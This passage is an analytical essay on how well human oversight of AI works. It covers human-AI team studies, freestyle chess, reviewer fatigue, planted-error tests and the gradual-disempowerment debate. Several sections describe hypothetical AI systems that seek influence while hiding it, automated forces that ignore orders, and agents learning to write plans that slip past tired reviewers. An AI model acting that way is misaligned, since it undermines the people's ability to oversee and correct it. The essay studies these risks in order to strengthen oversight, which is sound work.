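A newer analysis of generative AI reaches much the same result from almost entirely different studies. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to search for experiments and extract the results from 420 papers. People did better with AI than without it (+0.53), but in the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (−0.35). The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, and the margins of error are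 too wide to show that the shortfall has grown. The true shortfall is probably a little smaller in both analyses, because the higher of two measured scores is more likely to have been raised by chance.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) offer a more hopeful reading in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that participants were told whether their answers were right in only ten. In the typical experiment, people worked through 30 cases with no practice. When people received both feedback and the AI's explanations, the pair tended to outperform the better of the person or the AI alone (+0.30). When they received only explanations, the pair tended to do worse (−0.31). No experiment had varied the feedback, so something else about those studies may account for the difference.

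This criticism of the experiments is fair, but it may not justify keeping a human reviewer. In three studies with detailed enough data, Berger and colleagues found that people who had a chance to learn came to side with a better-performing AI. Joint results may therefore improve with experience partly because people hand over more of the decisions. Many workplaces, including bail courts, also give people little or one-sided feedback to learn from.

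A human overseer can also be useful without raising average performance. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three things an overseer might achieve: taking over when the system fails, catching its errors, and doing better together with the system than either could alone. The meta-analyses measure only the third. Experiments with working software cannot measure the benefit a hospital gets from keeping radiologists in case the software stops working.

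### What happened to human help in chess

Chess once seemed to prove that people would always have something to add to a computer's play. *The Chess Master and the Computer* (Kasparov, 2010) describes a 2005 online tournament that people could enter with any computers they liked. Teams of people and computers dominated even the strongest computers playing alone. Two American amateurs with three computers won the tournament, beating grandmasters through their skill at directing the computers' analysis.

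Human-computer teams in freestyle chess may have had a smaller advantage over computers alone than their reputation suggests. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares the teams' games from 2005 to 2008 with games between computers, using a stronger program from 2013 to evaluate the moves. The teams took 85 of the top 100 places for how often their moves matched that program's choices, but their average error was slightly larger than the computers'.

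In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024) simulated such teams to see what happens as the machine becomes stronger than the human. They paired a program that imitates human play with one that learned only by playing itself. When the two disagreed, a third program chose between their moves. A win counted as 1 and a draw as 0.5.

| Who chose the moves, with partners of similar strength | Average score |
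|---|---|
| Self-taught program alone | 0.35 |
| Human-like program alone | 0.40 |
| Strong chess program choosing between them | 0.48 to 0.50 |
| Program trained to learn which partner to trust | 0.54 |
| Chooser that could simulate the rest of the game | 0.80 |

Knowing the partners mattered more than being very good at chess, which fits Kasparov's story about the amateurs. But when the self-taught partner became much stronger, neither realistic chooser could beat that partner when it played alone. The chooser that simulated the game still could, so the weaker partner still had some better moves to offer, but they were hard to find. That chooser also knew how the opponent would reply, which no real manager would know.

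Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and the main federation allows computers, has changed in the same way. Jon Edwards won the 32nd world championship with just two wins, one through a clerical error. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) recalls beating strong opponents a few years earlier by finding moves the engines had missed. In the championship, he spent 37 moves manoeuvring an opponent into advancing a pawn, a plan too long for the engines to detect, and still only drew. An anonymous post in the Lichess forum thread *ELO rating*, a weak source, reports 126 draws and no wins in the next championship.

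Draws in correspondence chess don't settle whether humans still contribute, because both players have engines and perfect play may well lead to a draw. A commenter in the forum debate *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess* proposes testing this by having players with engines face engines alone. Without that test, we can say only that any human contribution has become very hard to see.

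Chess is also unusually favourable to machines because both sides see the whole board, so a human player has no private information. A compliance officer, unlike a grandmaster, can gather information the machine doesn't have, for example by telephoning an employer, and so may stay useful long after the machine becomes better at assessing everything in the file.

### Why a fairly reliable machine is hard to supervise

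John Zerilli and colleagues (2019) divide the difficulty of monitoring into four problems. The machine may work too fast, or in too complicated a way, for a person to follow (capacity). People can't watch for rare events for long (attention). They come to assume that the machine is right (attitude), and they lose the skills they would need to take over (skill). These problems need different remedies. A break may restore attention, for example, but it won't help someone follow thousands of trades a second.

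They argue that the danger is greatest when a machine is reliable but imperfect, because people watch it less closely than a bad machine and it still makes more errors than a nearly perfect one. In an invented example, reviewers catch 95% of errors when a machine is wrong on 20% of cases, 40% when it is wrong on 5%, and none when it is wrong on 0.1%. The errors that get through are 1%, 3% and 0.1% of all cases, so the machine with the 5% error rate does the most harm.

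Whether such a peak exists depends on how quickly attention falls. When a machine's error rate drops from 20% to 5%, more errors get through only if the share that reviewers miss rises more than fourfold. If reviewers already miss 60% of errors, a fivefold improvement in the machine means fewer errors get through, even if reviewers stop paying attention entirely. The experiments on monitoring also suggest that a machine's consistency, as well as its accuracy, makes people less attentive.

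Zerilli and colleagues conclude that institutions generally shouldn't use a tool for high-stakes decisions unless it is significantly better than people at making them. They would split a large decision into parts, give the machine the parts it does almost perfectly, and leave people with absorbing work. They make an exception for a weaker tool that has information people lack, because its visible faults keep people alert.

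The rule is sensible, but it doesn't distinguish being better than people from being nearly perfect. One of the paper's own examples is a program that predicted US Supreme Court rulings with 75% accuracy, against 60% for legal experts. Following the program would beat the experts on average, but it is wrong one time in four, which is clearly often enough that someone should check its predictions.

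### Errors too rare to notice

An average can also hide the errors that matter most. Suppose that in every 10,000 cases, people make 200 mistakes that cost $10,000 each, while a machine makes 50 mistakes of that size and one that costs $5 million.

| Per 10,000 cases | Correct | Ordinary errors | Catastrophic errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 200 | 0 | $2 million |
| Machine | 99.49% | 50 | 1 | $5.5 million |

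The machine makes about a quarter as many errors and costs almost three times as much. A trial of 2,000 cases probably wouldn't reveal the higher cost, because it has an 82% chance of containing no catastrophe. It would take about 30,000 cases without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000. Software can also repeat one fault across every case it handles, as Robodebt did, while different people tend to make different mistakes.

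"Better than people" should mean causing less total harm than people do, counting rare disasters on both sides. When there are too few cases to estimate the risk of disaster, limiting what the system can do is safer than trusting its average performance. For example, a bank can cap automatic loans, and a company can deny an agent write access to its live database.

A human reviewer added as a safeguard will see few faults if the machine is reliable. Suppose the machine makes one fault in 1,000 cases and the reviewer checks 200 cases a day. She will see an average of one fault per five-day week, and in about 37% of weeks she will see none. At two minutes a case, she spends over 33 hours a week on review. If she earns $60 an hour and catches half the faults, each one she catches costs $4,000. That expense is well justified if a fault would kill someone, but not if it would misprice a delivery.

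Her manager also can't tell how well she is doing. If she reports six faults one quarter and three the next, the machine may have improved or she may have stopped looking. The faults she misses don't appear in her reports, and it may take months for anyone to discover them elsewhere.

### Ways to keep supervision working

Planted errors address this uncertainty most directly. Two a day would give the reviewer 130 in a 13-week quarter, enough to estimate her detection rate to within about nine percentage points. They would also raise the share of faulty cases from one in 1,000 to about one in 92, which may help her notice the real ones too. But people have to invent the planted errors, and if these are easier to spot than real ones, the measured rate will be too high. They also cannot measure how well she detects kinds of fault that nobody has thought of.

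Asking a supervisor to judge each case before seeing the machine's output uses up most of the time that the machine saves. The results from physicians and analysts suggest that it also does little to protect people from bad advice. It makes more sense on a small sample of cases, to measure how much the supervisor relies on the machine.

Prompting people to look harder may also fail, because some see the contradictory evidence and follow the machine anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish them from people who never look at the evidence. They describe an early cockpit simulation in which pilots received an automated checklist instruction to shut down the wrong engine. 75% did so, compared with 25% of pilots using a traditional checklist. Pilots who didn't look at the instruments need a reason to check them, while those who looked and still followed the checklist need a better idea of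 when it is wrong.

Rotating reviewers can relieve boredom, but each reviewer then sees fewer faults and has even less chance to learn to recognize them. If a real fault appears about once a week and five people take turns, each sees one about every five weeks.

Practice without the machine matters most where a person may have to take over, as pilots do. But practicing on live cases can add errors. If the reviewer decides 50 of her 1,000 weekly cases unaided and gets 2% of them wrong, she adds almost one error a week, which nearly doubles the total. She could instead practice on old cases with known answers, where her mistakes would do no harm.

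Sorting cases by difficulty looks the most promising, because it changes the reviewer's task instead of asking her to try harder. If the machine can pick out the 20% of cases that contain 80% of its faults, she reads 40 cases a day instead of 200. She then has ten minutes for each instead of two, and about one in 250 of those cases is faulty. In-Mind recommends a version of this in which the machine also accounts for each person's strengths.

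The evidence for dividing work between people and AI has improved but is still thin. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned each of them separate parts of a task in advance, and the average gain in those three (+0.22) could easily be due to chance. *AutoAnalysis* found that some division of labour went with better joint results, but the researchers warn that other features of those experiments may explain the better results.

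People may prefer supervising an AI to checking each of its decisions. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), workshop participants had 20 minutes to check 82 AI-graded exam answers, or under 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They felt better about looking for the AI's typical mistakes or making sure that borderline students got a fair grade. The workshops were small and measured participants' preferences, not how many errors they caught.

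Sorting fails when the machine gives a wrong answer with high confidence. In the example, a fifth of the faults, or one every five weeks, would pass unreviewed, and any of them could be catastrophic. The institution would still need to check a random sample of the easy cases and limit the damage any one of them could do.

### Whether overseeing wears people down

All these measures depend on a reviewer who is capable and stays capable. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who approves an agent's actions all day gets tired, loses track of what it is doing and gets less practice in the skills needed to judge it. They recommend most of the measures above, as well as enforced breaks and freeing overseers from output targets that reward approval. They don't test any of these, and they admit that monitoring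 reviewers' behaviour can turn into workplace surveillance.

The argument is strongest on attention, which seemed to fade over a session among Anthropic's testers. It is weaker on lasting damage. Much of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from users' own reports or from people who were using AI for something else. One study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this is weak evidence that software engineers become worse at catching an agent's mistakes.

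Some evidence conflicts with the claim. Experienced users of Claude Code interrupted the agent more often than beginners did, and users who approved nearly every action still rejected many plans. Long-serving airline pilots could mostly still fly by hand, though they could not navigate well, and Virginia's judges seem to have relied on their score less over time. This evidence doesn't refute the claim, but it suggests that repetitive approvals wear people down more than decisions that interest them do.

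Mitchell and colleagues reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine, they say, returns pages for a person to judge, while someone supervising an agent has to authorise a series of actions as they happen. That difference is real, but it is also a reason to change what the supervisor has to authorise. Mitchell and colleagues accept that better tools would help, but doubt that tools can make up for long shifts or a reviewer's lack of expertise.

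They also describe how the problem could reinforce itself. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents may learn to produce plans that are easy to skim, even if nobody intends this. The idea is plausible but remains a hypothesis. A developer could test it by planting the same errors in the plans of successive versions of an agent and comparing how many rested reviewers miss.

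## From many bounded tasks to control of institutions

People outside the task could often take back authority that a machine should not have had. A law officer's advice ended Robodebt's averaging, Michigan reviewed its fraud findings, and the US Air Force stopped Patriot from firing without permission. These people could step in because they didn't depend on the machine they were correcting. People could lose control of whole institutions only if such outsiders disappeared or came to depend on the machines too.

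In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that replacing people with AI step by step could permanently end human influence over economies, states and culture. Companies, governments and individuals would only have to keep choosing whatever worked better or cost less; no AI would need to seize power or even want it.

### Why institutions have served people

The argument has six claims:

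1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. They do so partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people's work and judgement.
3. If AI supplies the work and judgement, people lose influence of both kinds.
4. Where institutions already reward harmful behaviour, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
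5. Economies, states and cultures affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If all of them drift away from what people want, people could end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim. In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Businesses in such an economy have to pay people and sell things to them, so they produce much of what people want without anyone planning it. A government likewise needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army, and even a dictator needs guards, who might refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that this dependence may have done more than elections to keep governments responsive.

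Their best evidence is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income and so can be less responsive to its citizens. To see why, suppose a government gets $60 of every $100 in revenue from taxes on wages. If half the workforce strikes, it loses $30. If AI companies later do most of the work and wage taxes bring in only $6, the same strike costs it $3. Citizens can still vote, but a government that ignored them would risk a tenth as much money.

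Oil wealth doesn't make the loss inevitable. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one, so democratic laws and habits can evidently survive decades of oil wealth. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians to run it. No country has yet reached the point where the state hardly needs its people at all, so we don't know what would happen then.

Kulveit and colleagues apply similar reasoning to culture. An idea that ruined the communities that believed it tended to die out with them, which limited how harmful ideas could become. If AI systems write, recommend and repeat ideas to one another, a harmful idea may spread without healthy human believers.

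### How a loss in one place could spread

A healthy institution may not be able to rescue a failing one. If AI took people's jobs, for example, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would then rely on a state that no longer needed them. The payments might be generous, but people would have little leverage if a later government cut them.

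Institutions also influence one another, whether or not this helps anyone. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape laws and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing people could do the same, and their profits would grow as they succeeded. A country that refused to replace people might preserve its citizens' influence but fall behind richer and better-armed rivals.

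The result might look like success at first, because people get richer even as their share of decisions shrinks. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment seems much easier to reach, and it could last a long time without becoming absolute.

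The claim that the loss of human control would be irreversible is the hardest to support. Oppressive governments have often looked permanent and then fallen. Kulveit and colleagues answer that those governments still needed human soldiers and workers, who could desert them, whereas AI-run security forces might predict and stop a revolt before it began. This explains how the loss could become permanent, but the evidence for it is necessarily indirect. Estimates of the risk are personal judgements. Kulveit and colleagues quote Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50% chance that people would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to extinction.

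### Christiano and measurable targets

Paul Christiano's earlier *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a similar outcome that comes about in a different way. It starts from the fact that trial and error works best on goals that are easy to measure. For example, it is easier to reduce reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to persuade someone than to help her find out what is true. Machine learning widens this gap because it can try far more ways of meeting a measurable goal than people can.

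Institutions would correct the targets for a while. Eventually, Christiano thinks, correcting them would become too complicated for people, and machines that also optimized for something measurable would take over. Police might then lower complaints by suppressing them, and investors might be surrounded by advisers who only made them feel influential. The software company had a mild version of this problem when it set a target for pull requests but none for reviewing them.

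Christiano also describes a more sudden failure. Training might produce systems that seek influence, because performing well in training would help them gain it. Such systems would be helpful until so much depended on them that people could not recover if many failed at once. Or a general might issue an order and find that the automated army ignored it.

| | Kulveit and colleagues | Christiano: measurable targets | Christiano: influence-seeking systems |
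|---|---|---|---|
| Why people lose control | Institutions stop needing them | AI pursues targets that leave out what people care about | Some AI systems want influence and hide it |
| If every AI did what its user meant | It could still happen | It would be much less likely | It would not happen |
| What people would notice | Possibly rising prosperity | Good figures and a vague sense that something is wrong | Sudden failures or ignored orders |

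In Christiano's account, the two dangers arise if researchers fail to make AI systems try to do what people intend. The most distinctive claim by Kulveit and colleagues is that success at this would not be enough. Christiano's account is more closely connected to bounded tasks, since every such task needs a score. An institution that gives more of its work to machines has to manage more of it by scores, including work it used to leave to judgement because nobody knew how to score it.

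### Three further premises

Even if the task-level argument holds for every bank, court and hospital, people could still control their countries. Concluding that they would lose that control requires at least three more premises.

Because tasks are linked, people may not regain control of a decision by taking back one task alone. A single task is often easy to take back. A bank, for example, could hire a few more loan officers and have them read every file again. But if one AI had written each applicant's accounts, another had valued the house and a third had confirmed the job, the officers would be making decisions from files they could not independently check.

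The collision alarm shows that such links can exist, since one crew can't safely ignore it while the other obeys. But most of the other cases fit the premise badly. Patriot and Robodebt each lost authority without causing the systems around them to fail, perhaps because people still ran most of those systems.

Another premise of the argument is that the people who set aims depend on machines for advice about those aims. Otherwise, they can still change the rules, even if they see little of individual cases. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. The data analysts who adopted an agent's preferences show how this dependence could develop without anyone noticing. Unlike the analysts, however, politicians have opponents who are paid to disagree with them. Coding-agent users also often rejected plans, even though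 they approved nearly every command.

Finally, people must be unable to rebuild lost skills and staff in time. Suppose an agency with 1,000 caseworkers replaces all but 40 with a program. If each experienced worker can train four newcomers at once and training takes three years, the agency has 200 caseworkers after three years and 1,000 after six. If it had kept 200, it would need only three years. Whether six years is too long depends on how much harm the program does in the meantime.

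The decline can begin before a machine is able to do the job. Students may avoid a profession they expect AI to take over, and employers may stop training people for it, which Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. The studies of pilots and colonoscopy gave mixed evidence on whether experienced staff lose skill, but a profession can also disappear because nobody new joins it.

If each of the three premises had a 50% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance of all three holding would be one in eight. They probably aren't independent, because tightly linked systems give people fewer chances to practise, and people with less practice need more advice. If the premises always held or failed together, the chance would be 50%. So multiplying the probabilities probably understates the danger.

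### Whether people would keep control by overseeing

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case against this picture in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They accept that AI's abilities will probably keep growing without limit. But they argue that what matters is power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and that people can decide how much of it to give a capable machine. They also think AI should be compared with people who have AI to help them, since tools have always made people more powerful.

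Narayanan and Kapoor agree with much of the argument about single tasks. They expect that a person who has to approve every AI action will either start to approve actions without scrutiny or lose out to a less safe competitor. But they regard approval of every action as an extreme form of oversight. An organisation can also audit a system before using it, limit its access, make its actions reversible and build in automatic shut-offs. They predict that a growing share of jobs will consist of controlling AI and specifying what it should do, much as factory work shifted from making things by hand to running machines.

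They expect markets to favor better control of AI, because badly controlled AI makes too many costly mistakes. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo did well with a strong reputation for safety, while Uber, which was known for being lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. Where competition has rewarded carelessness, as in meatpacking and on steamboats, regulation has made companies bear the costs.

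This is a serious answer to the claim that competition must push people out. It works best when a harm is easy to trace to its cause, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that it has worked less well for social media, where the harm is hard to trace. A slow loss of influence would be even harder to trace to one product. They also leave out military AI, although automated security forces are central to the worry about states. They take inequality, concentrated power and democratic decline seriously, but think such harms are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

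Their prediction about jobs depends on oversight remaining human work. theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, objects that nobody has explained why an AI could not also manage other AIs. Coding agents already provide some evidence for this objection, because Anthropic's classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than its testers did. People kept higher-level control by writing the classifier's rules, but a few engineers can write rules for a very large number of users.

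A society could keep human control and still lose much of what Kulveit and colleagues want to protect. If 20 people can supervise work that 2,000 used to do, those 20 may be fully in charge, but the other 1,980 can no longer apply pressure by refusing to work. Narayanan and Kapoor argue mainly about whether people control the machines, and less about how many people the institutions will need.

### How both sides restated their views in 2026

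Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends the framework "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as AI that improves itself. That condition matters because people who fear gradual disempowerment often expect AI to keep improving until it can do nearly everything. He also thinks jobs will change radically, but no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

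Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also concede in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that institutions, which they call an important source of stability, need serious reform to keep serving their purpose. They want society to invest much more in resilience, its ability to absorb shocks. They report that expert reviewers rejected research papers written by leading agents, which they take as evidence that AI is still much better at tasks with checkable answers than at open-ended ones. They plan to repeat the test as models improve.

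On the other side, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, another reply from 2026, accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The logic is sound because a slow start is compatible with either view. But this argument doesn't show that AI will break the pattern of earlier technologies, and a slow start does give institutions time to respond.

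### Delegation that people can take back

One objection is that an institution that can switch a machine off has only delegated its decisions, just as a homeowner who can dismiss her builder keeps authority over her house. This is right about several of the cases. A programmer can turn auto mode off today and approve every command again, so she has given up very little authority, even if she never does it.

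But a right to take authority back is useful only if its holder finds out that she should use it, has a replacement for the machine, and can afford the change. Wiener's factory owner found out too late. The cost can also rise until using the right makes no sense. Suppose a system will do $10 million of harm over its remaining life, and switching it off costs $2 million now, a cost that doubles every two years. After about four and a half years, switching it off costs more than leaving it on, even though the institution still has the formal authority to do so.

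The objection does shift the burden of proof to anyone who thinks a delegation has become a loss of authority. They should be able to say what now prevents people from reversing it. Making actions reversible, as Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, would help make it easier to take back authority, though it can't bring back staff who have left.

### Machines that serve people better

Perhaps losing control would not matter if the machines did what people wanted. Human officials designed Robodebt, and human judges jailed people who posed little risk. A trustworthy AI might apply the law more fairly than they did. It could also explain to each voter how a bill would affect her, a service that mainly companies and lobby groups can afford now. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI delegates that would argue for people's interests.

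This objection is the most attractive, but it leaves open whom the AI would serve. An AI that faithfully serves a company will help it replace its workers, and one that serves a government may help it ignore its citizens. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz expects people to lose control even if every AI is aligned with its user and developer, because people will keep voluntarily giving AI more power. If everyone's AI were equally capable, people might use it to agree on limits, but they would have to reach that agreement even though anyone who broke it would gain an advantage.

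Some people would accept a good outcome without human control. One contributor to *AI 161 Part 2 Every Debate on AI* imagines a single superintelligent AI that enforces a few firm limits and otherwise lets people live as they choose. The contributor finds this appealing but would not really say that humans remain in control. Whether this arrangement would be a catastrophe depends partly on whether self-government is valuable in itself or only as a way to get good results.

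Even someone who cares only about results has a reason to keep human control. She might be wrong about the machine now, or an update might make it worse. The resulting bad decisions may continue for some years if people can still correct the machine, but indefinitely if they can't.

### What people could observe early

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking figures such as AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, and how complicated laws have become. These would show how widely institutions use AI, but a high figure need not be bad. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that people who use AI to write all their code may have gained power by doing so. Three narrower measurements would better indicate whether people could still take a task back.

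| What to measure | How to measure it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of switching the system off | Switch it off for a planned period and record delays, errors and staff needed | The cost keeps rising and no replacement is ready |
| People able to do the task | Test staff without the machine and count trainees | Fewer pass each year and few newcomers start |
| Effect of overrides | Follow a random sample to the final outcome | People override the machine, but the result stays the same |

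Switching off a system becomes more disruptive as the system becomes more useful, so growing disruption doesn't by itself show that the system controls an institution. Losing electricity would be more disruptive now than a century ago, but the grid doesn't control how people use it. The disruption is more worrying when an institution can't change to another system or return the work to its staff. A hospital could test whether it has these options one department at a time, which would also give doctors some practice doing the work themselves.

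Counting qualified people is simpler, but job titles are an unreliable guide to who is qualified. An agency may still employ 200 caseworkers, of whom only 30 can calculate a payment by hand. Age also matters, because 30 people who will retire in five years provide less long-term capacity than 15 who have just finished training. *I started with a workplace question* raises the related concern that people may become less able to challenge AI outputs while formally remaining in the loop.

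Overrides that leave the outcome unchanged are perhaps the clearest sign that authority has passed to the system, but override rates do not distinguish them from overrides that change the outcome. The Australian tribunal, for example, can reportedly only send a case back to the same system. If it overruled 100 assessments and the system returned the original answer in 90, all 100 would count as overrides, but only ten outcomes would have changed.

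*A few quick thoughts* also recommends sending overseers cases they should flag, the same planted-error test that could be used on loan officers and coders. A commenter there objects that this can miss institutional failures, such as a manager who fails to act on a correct warning for fear of legal liability. A better test would follow the planted error past the reviewer and record whether anyone with the power to stop the system did so, and how long it took.
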